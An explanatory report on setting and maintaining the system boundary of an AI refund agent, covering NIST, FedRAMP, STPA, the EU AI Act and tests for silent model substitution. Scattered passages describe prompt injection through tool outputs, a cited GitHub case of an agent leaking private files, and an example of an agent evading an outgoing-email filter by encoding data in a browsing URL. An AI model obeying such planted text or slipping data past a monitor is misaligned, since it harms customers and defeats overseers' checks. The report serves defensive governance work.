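| Third-party components | Hosted model (version recorded, reached by API), payments API, parcel tracking through MCP | Map 4.1; Generative AI Profile |
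| Controls on third-party components | Approved tools only; refunds are the only payment operation; staff review terms and release notes each quarter | Map 4.2; ISO/IEC 42001, B.10.3; Berkeley profile |
| Interactions between agents | The main model sends the email writer a note; the email writer cannot reach the payments API | Berkeley profile |
| Role | Customer of the AI lab; producer and provider of the assistant | ISO/IEC 42001, 4.1 |
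| Register and management system | Entry 14 in the AI inventory; within the certified scope "UK online customer service" | Govern 1.6; ISO/IEC 42001, 4.3 |

The retailer set the figures of £100 and 20 wrong refunds itself, because the frameworks call for limits but don't specify them. The fifth line also draws on Map 3.5, which covers documented processes for human oversight.

Writing a limit into the scope statement doesn't enforce it. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still has no meaningful controls when it acts. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework set objectives, but neither by itself defines a format for actions or a language for policies. Koch relies on public descriptions of the ISO standards and doesn't analyse them clause by clause.

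Koch's remedy is to rewrite each requirement as a tuple, an ordered list of seven items: κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩. The retailer's £100 limit would become:

- a, who acts: the refund assistant.
- x, the type of action: issuing a refund.
- r, the resource affected: the retailer's account with the payments company.
- φ, the condition: the order exists, nobody has refunded it yet, and the amount is £100 or less.
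- δ, the decision: allow the refund if the condition holds, and otherwise send the case to staff.
- ε, the evidence: a log entry with the order, the amount and the rule applied.
- o, the accountable owner: the head of customer service.

The exercise exposes gaps in the original sentence. "Pays up to £100 alone" allows two £100 payments for the same order, which the condition in the tuple rules out. The exercise also requires the retailer to name an owner.

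Only some lines of a scope statement can become automatic checks. Koch reserves these checks for cases where software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, blocking the action would be tolerable, and a later review would come too late. The refund limit meets these conditions, but Koch would handle a requirement such as treating customers fairly through design, audits and human review.

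Such checks usually sit in the orchestration code, where it sends tool calls. This suits the retailer, which owns that code even when another company owns the tool. Koch illustrates the method with a purchasing agent but hasn't tested it on a deployed system.

### The missing rule for inclusion

The sixth and seventh lines of the sample statement list the components as if the retailer already knew what they were. Under NIST's wording in Map 4, the retailer can't leave out a component merely because another company supplies it. But the wording applies to components "of the AI system", and NIST gives no test for what counts as one. The parcel-tracking tool relies on the courier's scanners and depot software, and the payments API relies on card networks and the customer's bank. Each of these can cause a wrong refund, and no retailer could map them all.

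Ziosi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after reviewing the literature on each stage of risk management. They found limited practical guidance on drawing boundaries for systems that are composite, modular or built from vendors' products. They also found no standard way for an organisation to list a system's dependencies, or the responsibilities where two parts meet, when it sets its scope. In their view, these gaps create blind spots at the points of integration and weaken accountability further down the supply chain.

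Roles offer little help because advanced AI blurs them. Companies such as Microsoft and Google are both providers and producers, and a customer that fine-tunes a model starts to resemble a producer. Ziosi and colleagues mention AI bills of materials, which list a product's components, as one proposal for making supply chains more transparent. The retailer would learn more about what it buys from these, but it would still have to decide how far down the chain to ask for one.

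Their paper sorts open problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, and a failure to apply what people already agree on. They place boundary determination in the second type, so on their view the retailer won't find the answer by applying current standards more diligently. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately offer no solution and assign the problem to regulators, developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies. They write mainly about general-purpose AI and its developers, but the finding also applies to the refund assistant because it is composite and depends on vendors.

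Without a rule for what counts as part of the system, two careful retailers could run identical assistants and describe them differently. One might list parcel tracking as a component and check a sample of statuses each week, while the other treats it as outside the system and doesn't check it. Both can fill in every line of the scope statement. If each then publishes an error rate for "the system", the second retailer's rate may look better because it leaves out wrong refunds that began with an outdated tracking status.

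*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes the same difficulty in finance, where banks, vendors, assessors and regulators each describe agents in their own terms. Regulators have limited ability to compare one firm's agents with another's. US federal security practice has a more definite concept, the authorization boundary, but it depends on who approves which components for operation.

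For components that an organisation can't see into, NIST's Playbook advises treating a third party that prevents or hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. It also suggests considering not deploying the system if mapping proves prohibitively difficult. If the tracking company refuses to explain how often it updates its statuses, the scope statement should therefore include the tool and note what the retailer doesn't know about it. Leaving the tool out would remove it from the monitoring plan, even though the refusal is a reason to monitor it more closely.

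## Deciding whether an external tool is inside the boundary

The retailer needs a test for what counts as part of its system, and neither NIST's AI framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 contains one. Older fields do have tests. Federal security officials, cloud assessors and safety engineers have all had to decide where a system stops, and their practice suggests three rules for a tool such as parcel tracking:

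- Control: include what the organisation can configure, approve or switch off.
- Data flow: include what handles the organisation's protected data or can affect the security of that data.
- Effect: include whatever can contribute to the harm under study.

Nobody devised these rules for AI agents, and the short wordings simplify their sources.

### Control: the authorization boundary

Before a US federal agency puts an information system into operation, a senior official has to accept its risks. NIST's glossary defines the *system boundary*, or authorization boundary, as all the components that this official is to authorize for operation, excluding separately authorized systems to which they connect.

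SP 800-37, NIST's 2018 guide to managing risk in federal information systems, explains how to choose those components. They are generally under the same "direct management", meaning budgetary, programmatic or operational authority and the accountability that goes with it. An agency may also consider whether components serve the same mission, have similar security needs, handle similar information or run in similar environments. The boundary also covers people and processes, so the retailer's would include the staff who approve refunds above £100.

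NIST uses buildings to show how the exclusion works. If an agency authorises a system together with the building that houses it, the entry checks fall inside the boundary. If the building instead provides the same protection as a shared service to the systems it houses, each system inherits that protection, the building stays outside the boundary, and a different person is responsible for the checks.

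The main advantage of the control rule is that it assigns duties to people who can carry them out. If the tracking company's server returns nonsense, the retailer's head of customer service can't repair it, so making them responsible for the repair doesn't protect customers. Leveson (2012) argues similarly in *Engineering a Safer World* that designers can be responsible only for the accident factors they can control.

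"Switch off" has to mean power over the component itself, not just the ability to disconnect from it. The retailer can stop calling any tool it likes, even a public website, so if disconnecting counted as control, the rule would exclude nothing that the assistant uses. The retailer can't shut down the tracking service or change how it works, so it doesn't control that service in the sense the rule requires.

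NIST's system boundary covers what an organisation protects "within the scope of its responsibilities", as well as what it directly controls. According to an appendix to SP 800-37, parts of a system, or even all of it, may be outside the direct control of the organisation that authorises it. For example, an agency that rents all its computing from a cloud company still has a system to authorise.

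### Data flow: the FedRAMP test

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for certifying cloud services. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a cloud provider to include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

FedRAMP (2026) defines most of these words broadly. "Handle" covers any action, from viewing data to deleting it. "Likely" means a reasonable degree of probability in context. An "information resource" can be a server, a piece of code, an employee or a policy. "Federal customer data" has a narrower definition, which covers what agencies and their users supply to the service but not the account information or usage statistics that the provider generates.

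The test replaced an older boundary policy. FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* proposed the test as a simpler approach and said that resources failing both halves should stay out of the assessment. The current version is already mandatory for providers seeking a first certification under 20x, FedRAMP's newer scheme based on measured outcomes. From 1 January 2027 it will also be mandatory for those seeking one under Rev5, the older scheme based on documented plans. Existing certificate holders have until their first independent assessment after that date to adopt it.

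FedRAMP doesn't govern a shop's refunds, but the retailer can use the same test by substituting its own protected data, such as customers' names, addresses, orders and payment records. This makes sense because a leaked address harms the customer equally, whoever owns the server. The second half of the test also covers parts that never handle the data. Code that issues access keys doesn't need to read addresses, but a flaw in it could expose every address the retailer holds.

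The data-flow rule works less well for harms that don't involve protected data. Suppose the assistant uses a public page of courier strike dates to decide how long a customer must wait before claiming a refund. The page neither holds nor exposes customer data, but one wrong date could delay hundreds of valid refunds.

### Effect: system-theoretic hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that starts from a harm and works back to its causes. Engineers use it in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, which the retailer could apply as follows:

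1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. One loss is money paid out that the retailer didn't owe. The matching hazard is an approved refund for a parcel that has arrived.
2. Model who controls what, and with what feedback. The language model directs the payments API, and the parcel status is part of its feedback.
3. List the unsafe control actions. One is requesting a refund when the parcel has arrived.
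4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen. The status could be a day old, the tracking server might not have replied, or an attacker could have altered the reply.

The fourth step often finds causes outside the system. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft lands but its automatic brakes don't engage, because the brake controller still registers the aircraft as airborne. One possible cause is a wet runway, where the wheels slide and turn too slowly for the controller to detect the landing. The controller isn't broken, and the runway is outside it. An outdated parcel status gives the refund assistant wrong information in the same way.

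Hazard analysis can also find harms that no single tool causes, the kind the Berkeley profile warns about. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to a calendar agent with three tools for listing events, changing events and sending emails. In their scenario, a user's appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and each tool works as designed.

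But Leveson and Thomas base STPA's system boundary on control rather than effect, and advise including the parts over which designers have "some control". In their example of a nuclear power plant, the wind may affect who dies after a release of radioactive material, but it belongs to the environment because engineers can't control it. The effect rule therefore adapts STPA by bringing inside the boundary all the causes identified in STPA's fourth step.

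STPA doesn't produce a unique boundary either. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used it to study AI coding agents inside an AI company and placed the boundary at the edge of the company. They expect other analysts would plausibly model the case differently, and they value the method for making such judgements open to audit. According to the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, written for software teams, a hazard that a team can't control may be out of scope, but the team should still document it because the risk may need managing by other means.

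### The argument for including every tool

The case for putting external tools inside the boundary has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation answers for the harms its system causes.
2. An external tool can cause or carry such harms.
3. Therefore the tool belongs inside the boundary.

NIST SP 800-37 supports the first premise by making organisations responsible and accountable for the risk they incur when they use external products and services. The publication is written for federal agencies, and a court might divide the blame for a wrong refund among several companies, but a customer whose kettle never arrived will still ask the retailer for the £40.

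The second premise is well supported. The tracking server can cause harm by returning yesterday's status, or pass on an attack if someone hides instructions to the model in a status message. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of agent security, warns that tool descriptions and outputs can become "hidden control channels" unless developers separate observation, instruction and execution. Doshi and colleagues cite a real case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

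But the conclusion also needs the premise that everything capable of causing such a harm belongs inside the boundary, which is too strong. A customer who lies about a missing kettle can cause a wrong refund, but nobody would list customers as components. In Leveson's example, the wind may carry toxic gas from a chemical plant towards nearby homes. The plant's designers have to prevent the release and give local authorities what they need to plan for an emergency, but they don't have to treat the weather as part of the plant. An organisation can meet its responsibility for a harm by guarding against causes outside its system, so the two premises show only that the retailer can't ignore the tool.

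The practical objection that nobody can test or change what another firm runs is only partly right. NIST accepts that the usual checks, such as testing before deployment and continuous monitoring, may not be feasible where an agency has little control over a provider and the service changes quickly. But even though the retailer can't read the tracking company's code or correct its faults, it can still test the service by looking up fifty parcels whose locations it already knows and counting the wrong answers.

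A good reply to the objection is to treat the tool as two parts. The retailer owns the connection, the permissions and the fallback (what happens when the tool fails), so these go inside the boundary. The service itself becomes a recorded dependency, which the retailer names and describes in the scope statement but does not claim to control.

FedRAMP's rules allow a similar split. They define a third-party information resource as one that is "not entirely included" in the assessment scope, so part of it may be inside. If the resource passes the data test, the provider must document four things about it. For parcel tracking, the retailer's version might read:

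| What FedRAMP asks for | Entry for parcel tracking |
|---|---|
| General usage and configuration | The assistant calls it through MCP and sends only a parcel number |
| Justification for use | It covers every courier that the retailer uses |
| Mitigation measures | The retailer's code accepts five known statuses and discards all other text |
| Compensating controls | Staff decide the claim if the status is missing or more than 24 hours old |

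*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a fuller record of what an agent may do, made before deployment and updated with each release. The record lists each tool's authority, the data it can reach, the approvals it needs and its side effects, but doesn't log what the agent did. It would show, for example, that the payments API can move money but parcel tracking can't.

Work on enforcement also supports putting the connection inside the boundary. Doshi and colleagues want software separate from the agent to check every tool call against rules before it runs. One such rule would block private data from any tool that can send data outside the organisation. They built a formal model of this arrangement and used a program to search its possible sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. They had not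 yet built the software for a working agent.

These checks can't make up for a poor fallback. Only the age check would catch an outdated "lost in transit", because that is one of the five accepted statuses, and the age check works only if the tracking company's time stamps are accurate. NIST says an agency that can't get enough assurance about a provider can add compensating controls, accept greater risk, hire a more trustworthy provider or do without the service. A retailer that records the dependency and does nothing else has accepted the risk, even if it doesn't realise this.

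### The rules applied to the refund assistant

In the table, the protected data are customers' personal details, orders and payment records. The harm under study is a wrong refund, which means paying a refund that isn't due, paying one twice or refusing one that is due.

| Component | Control | Data flow | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | Yes | Yes: it shapes what the model discloses | Yes |
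| Orchestration code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety filter | Yes | Yes: it reads every message | Yes: it can block a valid claim |
| Order search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email writer's instructions | Yes | Yes: they shape what emails disclose | No: the email writer runs after the payment |
| Hosted model | Partly: version and settings, not weights | Yes | Yes |
| Payments API | Partly: permissions and limits, not the service | Yes | Yes |
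| Parcel tracking | No | Arguable | Yes |

The rules agree on the first four components, all of which the retailer runs itself. The effect rule excludes the email writer's instructions only because of the harm chosen. If the harm were the disclosure of a customer's address, the rule would clearly include them. The rule's results therefore depend on the list of harms, and a retailer that lists only financial harms will miss the components that endanger privacy.

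Splitting the hosted model in the same way as parcel tracking would put the connection inside the boundary and the model, which decides every claim, outside it. The scope statement would then not cover how claims are decided. The retailer would do better to list the chosen model version and its settings as inside, test them with everything else, and record the lab's training and hosting as the dependency.

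Whether the parcel-tracking tool meets the data test depends on details. A parcel number doesn't identify anyone by itself, but someone with access to the courier's records could match it to an address. The tracking company's replies could also contain instructions that lead the model to disclose other data. Whether this is "likely" in FedRAMP's sense depends partly on the retailer's code. If the code discards everything except five statuses, the retailer has a fair argument that the tool doesn't meet the data test. The tool still meets the effect test, since a false status can cause a wrong refund.

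The retailer can combine the rules. It can use the effect rule to list the parts and outside causes, then use the control rule to divide each entry into what it manages and what it only records. Tracing the protected data afterwards would pick up anything that the list of harms missed, such as the email writer.

### Four harder cases

Suppose the retailer adds a read-only weather service so that the assistant can allow for storm delays. The retailer doesn't control the service, but no protected data leaves the system if the assistant sends only the name of a region. Whether a wrong forecast can affect refunds depends on how the assistant uses it. If the email only mentions the storm, a wrong forecast can't cause a wrong refund. If the assistant makes customers wait three more days in bad weather, a wrong forecast can delay a valid refund.

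"Read-only" means that the agent can't change anything at the service, but the service can still influence the agent through its replies. Accepting only a storm code from a fixed list would remove most of that influence. The tool's owner may also have supplied the "read-only" label. Doshi and colleagues note that MCP's tool labels are minimal and optional, and that its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. They propose compulsory labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its output can be trusted, though in an open market someone would still have to vouch for the labels.

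A payments service easily passes the data-flow and effect tests, but there is a serious case for leaving it outside the boundary. NIST's definition excludes separately authorised systems, and a payments company usually has its own regulators and auditors. On that reasoning, the retailer need not assess the company's card network. It still has to deal with the lost confirmation that causes its code to refund a £40 kettle twice. That fault arises in the connection between the two systems, and the retailer can fix it by giving each refund a unique reference and checking whether the payment went through before trying again.

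NIST advises caution about relying on a provider's own assessments, because their scope and rigour vary widely. For example, a payments company's card-security certificate may not cover how the company handles a repeated refund request.

An open web page is harder to place because it may have no supplier. If the assistant can browse couriers' service notices, anyone who can edit or comment on a page may be able to put text in front of the model. It makes more sense to treat a page as untrusted input from outside, like a customer's message, than to apply the effect rule alone, which would put every page the assistant might open inside the boundary. The browsing tool, the list of permitted sites and the limits on what the assistant may do after reading a page belong inside it.

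Reading a web page can also send data out. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives an example in which a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent gets around the filter by taking sensitive data from a database, encoding it in a web address and passing the address to its browsing tool, which the filter doesn't cover. A retailer that treated browsing as only reading would leave this route open. The data-flow rule covers it, as long as the retailer traces requests as well as replies.

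In the last case, the assistant negotiates with another company's agent, such as a courier's claims agent, to settle who pays for lost parcels. The retailer can't configure the courier's agent, has to send it customer data, and may get wrong refunds as a result. The same is true of some ordinary tools, but the claims agent works in the courier's interests and can adapt its arguments to the assistant's replies.

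Each agent may also be safe by itself. Leveson warns that when people combine existing systems, the safety constraints built into each may not control hazards that arise between them. For example, the courier's agent might offer to pay the customer directly, and the assistant might then close the claim. If the courier's agent is waiting for a confirmation that nobody knows to send, the customer gets nothing, and the failure falls outside both companies' boundaries.

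A joint authorization under SP 800-37 could cover this gap. Officials from different organisations share responsibility for one system and accept its risks together, for as long as they continue to agree. This might suit two government agencies, but a retailer and a courier arguing over money are less likely to manage it. The retailer's own boundary would therefore have to include limits on what the assistant may concede and disclose, and rules for when it must hand the case to staff. The retailer would record the courier's agent as a dependency, with the name of someone at the courier who answers for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can sanction an AI or hold it to account, so the name has to be a person's.

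### The cost of a wrong boundary

A boundary that is too narrow hides risk, as it would if the retailer left parcel tracking unmonitored. McCann compares everything a system can do with everything its policies cover, and identifies the uncovered abilities as the ones that cause incidents. (McCann wrote the paper at Mashin, a company, and argues for a design in which every action passes through one checkpoint. McCann concedes that such a design would enforce a bad policy as strictly as a good one.)

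NIST SP 800-37 describes a different problem, which is that boundaries that are too limited increase the number of systems an agency must manage separately and may inflate its spending on security and privacy. It doesn't mention hidden risk at this point, probably because NIST assumes that whatever one boundary leaves out will fall inside another. That assumption is reasonable within a government that authorises all its systems. It's less safe for a retailer, because a commercial tool the retailer leaves out may be in nobody else's assessment, or in one that ignores refunds.

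A narrow boundary can also make safety harder to achieve. Leveson's example is a launch hazard that engineers could control through the spacecraft, the launch site or the launch procedures. If they consider only the spacecraft, they may have to accept larger compromises in its design. Likewise, a retailer that studies only its prompt may write longer instructions about doubtful parcels, when asking the tracking company to add a time stamp would work better.

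A boundary that is too wide makes assessment unmanageable because it includes too many possible interactions. NIST warns that such a boundary complicates risk management unnecessarily. The eight components in the table form 28 pairs. If the retailer adds twelve upstream services, such as the courier's scanners and the customer's bank, there are 190 pairs, most of which the retailer can't observe.

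Agents with broad powers create a similar problem even when the list of components is short. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that conventional assessment requires a full list of a system's activities, which no assessor can write for a general-purpose agent. As a result, many such agents never get beyond the experimental stage. Organisations usually restrict what the agent can do until it fits the assessment, which gets the system approved but limits it to narrower, more procedural work. Doshi and colleagues favour task-specific agents for much the same reason.

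### The status of NIST's overlays for agents

NIST had not published SP 800-53 overlay text for single-agent or multi-agent systems by 20 October 2026, when it renamed the overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS. It had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

In that outline, NIST (2026) planned a series of five reports. The first explains the method, and the others cover predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents, in that order. The last report, NISTIR 8605D, covers both single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two reports by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June), but in October the project page still listed only the outline. NIST intends to release the other drafts during 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow.

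The agent overlays may not settle which tools belong inside the boundary, because an overlay helps an agency select controls, and under SP 800-37 the agency sets the authorization boundary earlier, while preparing. The outline for predictive AI lists controls on information exchange, data leaving the system and the origin of components. Similar controls for agents would help the retailer protect its connection to the tracking company. The overlay series assumes that an organisation already applies NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems, the middle of three levels. Few retailers will have done so, though NIST has said it may revise the assumption.

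## When the boundary moves during operation

The retailer set its system boundary when it wrote the scope statement, but the refund assistant keeps changing, sometimes without anyone at the retailer deciding that it should. A supplier may update a model or tool, the agent may find a new tool or create sub-agents, and its memory or permissions may grow. Each of these changes makes a different part of the scope statement wrong.

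### Four kinds of change

A supplier can replace a model or alter a tool without changing its address. The retailer's code still gets answers in the usual format and reports no error. The scope statement still names the right supplier, but the retailer's test results now describe a version it no longer uses. If the lab gives each version its own name, the retailer can request a specific version (called pinning) and read the release notes. Otherwise, it has to compare new answers with saved ones to detect changes.

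Tools need two checks. The retailer can save the approved name, description and inputs of each MCP tool and block the tool if any of that text changes. This would catch a rewritten description, but not a tracking server that starts returning older statuses while its description stays the same. The test lookups of known parcels would catch that.

An agent can also find a tool that nobody listed. Suppose the tracking company adds a tool for filing compensation claims against couriers. The next time the assistant's software connects, it receives the new tool with the others, and the model may call it. The scope statement's list of components is then incomplete. Its application scope may also be wrong, because claiming money from a courier is different from refunding a customer. This change is easy to notice because every call passes through the retailer's orchestration code, which can check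 the tool's name against an approved list first. A weekly log review would also find it, but only after the claim had been filed.

If the main model could start its own sub-agents, perhaps one for each parcel in a large order, the scope statement would omit those agents, their messages and their permissions. Many would finish before the next inventory. Others might run too long, because stopping a parent agent doesn't recall the sub-agents it has already given tasks and access keys, as Stanford Law School points out. The orchestration code would need to record each sub-agent's parent, tools, and start and end times. In the refund assistant, any sub-agent other than the email writer is a clear warning sign.

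When memory or permissions grow, the list of components stays correct, but the description of what they do becomes outdated. A manager might raise the £100 refund limit to £250 during a Christmas backlog and forget to lower it. Comparing the live settings with the scope statement every night would catch this. Memory is harder to check because its contents change by design. If the assistant kept notes on customers, a note that someone "often claims" could lead it to refuse a valid refund months later. The retailer could run the same test cases with the current memory and with an empty one, and compare the decisions.

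### Detecting a silent change to a hosted model

Researchers have studied the silent replacement of a hosted model more closely than the other changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On a test of whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

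GPT-4's drop in accuracy looks worse than it was. Half the test numbers were prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite, so it scored about 50%, the same as always answering "composite". It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. The March version had scored only 59.6% without that instruction.

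OpenAI offered the two versions as separately dated snapshots, so the study also doesn't show a silent change, but it does show the risk of moving to a newer version without retesting. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code in June, and a similar change could break orchestration code that requires tool calls in an agreed format.

Detecting an unannounced change takes statistics, because a model can answer the same question differently even when nothing has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a set of answers from a trusted copy of a model with a set from the API under test. The answers are continuations of 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages, with an average of ten per passage. The test counts how often two continuations have the same token in the same position, then checks whether continuations agree more within each set than between the sets.

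Researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which companies offer a model) that served Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would explain one or two. Each audit cost less than $1.

The retailer can't download the lab's model, as Gao and colleagues could with Llama, so it can compare the API only with its own earlier samples. That comparison would reveal a change, but not whether the model was the advertised one to begin with. *You've Changed* (2025) takes this approach, comparing text that developers collect at different times, and suggests that they share the cost through community-run observatories. For models with public weights, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports a test that detects more substitutions than earlier tests for the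 same number of queries.

Frequent checks also have to be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and asked for one token, along with its log probabilities. These numbers reflect how likely each candidate token was, and they shift slightly when the model's weights change. The researchers estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

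They then monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not confirm the changes. Of the providers they asked, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method also needs an API that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

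A later method avoids this requirement. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for short prompts on which a model's two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. Such a prompt produces both tokens over repeated requests, even with the model's randomness set to zero. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers checked 53 live endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

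Together AI, one of the providers, confirmed one of the eight in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with about twice as many parameters. A customer who had pinned that version by name would still have received the other model.

The risk is greater for companies that buy access through a reseller (also called a relay). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that 11 of 24 endpoints at unofficial resellers failed a check of the model's identity. Three tests from autumn 2026 cover this market.

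In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models consistently pick some options more often than others, so 50 answers to each of five prompts are enough to compare a relay with 5,000 stored answers from the official service. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It can also raise an alarm when a relay serves the right model with different settings.

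*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which tool a model picks when several do the same job. In 15 comparisons using unchanged models with added system prompts, its test raised one false alarm, while Gao and colleagues' test raised ten and the rank-based test eight. These alarms are false only if the test is meant to detect whether the weights have changed. The retailer would also want to know about a hidden prompt, so the tests that react more readily to prompts may be more useful to it. A relay could also evade *AgentProv*'s test by sending half of its requests to the genuine model.

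The third test concerns reasoning effort, a paid setting that makes a model reason for longer before it answers. A relay can charge for high effort and request less without telling the customer. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes a test that sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid setting and once at a lower one. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

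The auditor keeps an imaginary stake and bets part of it on the paid answer each time. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching £20. A large enough win is therefore good evidence that the paid setting makes a difference, and the auditor can stop as soon as it happens. Six of the seven commercial relays audited failed on at least one model. The method could certify only 20 of the 27 models tested, so it doesn't suit every service.

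| Test | What it compares | Requests per check | Result in controlled trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Wording of continuations | 250 | Median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | Likelihood of the first token | 10 | Score of 0.915 |
| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | First token on tied prompts | 15 | Score of 0.9 |
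| Miao and colleagues | Picks from short lists | 250 | More than 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models |
| Wang and colleagues | Choice among equivalent tools | 1,000 | Caught all 630 substitutions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers at two effort settings | 14 or more | 96.3% of downgraded services failed certification |

The scores in the second and third rows are the probability that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results can't be used to rank the methods, because detecting a different model is far easier than detecting one step of extra training, which both of Chauvin's tests can often do. A supplier that recognises the test requests could answer them with the original model. None of the tests shows whether refunds have got worse, so after an alarm the retailer still has to rerun its refund cases.

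### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Once the retailer has noticed a change, it has to decide whether to repeat its assessment. The EU AI Act has a rule on this for high-risk systems. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper written with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, explains when a later change calls for a new conformity assessment.

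Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" if it meets both of these conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

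The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, since refunds don't obviously fall under any of the areas the Act lists, which include education, employment and law enforcement. But the retailer may own other systems that are high-risk. In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification unless they were foreseen in the initial assessment.

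A model update is harder to classify. If the vendor of the hiring tool replaces its underlying model and accuracy changes significantly, the classification depends on whether the initial assessment allowed for such updates. Similarly, under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Providers therefore have a reason to anticipate as many changes as possible. A plan that names the tests a new model must pass would be more credible evidence of foresight than a statement that the model may change.

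The rule also applies to each system separately. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. A planned update improves the scores for elderly patients, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the downstream systems now receive scores unlike those they were tested on, and may perform worse even though they haven't changed. The refund assistant would have the same problem if the tracking company began to mark parcels as lost after five days instead of ten.

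In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidance on substantial modification. The draft it had published in May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), deals only with whether a system is high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the draft does cover connected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company therefore shouldn't expect to avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among several agents.

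The missing guidance could still arrive before the high-risk duties begin. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives their expected start as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Both dates come from a political agreement reached in May 2026.

### A new tool chosen at run time

Suppose the hiring tool is an agent that finds and uses an outside service to score video interviews. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on three points in the definition.

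It's debatable whether the system has changed, but treating the new service as a change fits the purpose of the rule better. The assessment can't have measured the accuracy or bias of a service that wasn't there, and that service is now helping to rank people. CERRE also lists the addition of external tools among the changes that may alter a system's risks. The vendor could still argue that it sold an agent able to find tools, and that the agent is doing what it could do on the first day.

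The vendor might also say that it foresaw the change. That would be convincing if its assessment covered a defined class of tools, with limits and tests for each. A permission such as "the agent may use any available tool" sets no limits that an assessor could check.

The tool's effect also matters. A tool that scores faces and voices could easily change how the system treats different groups of applicants, which bears on the Act's requirements, but one that only converts a CV to plain text probably wouldn't.

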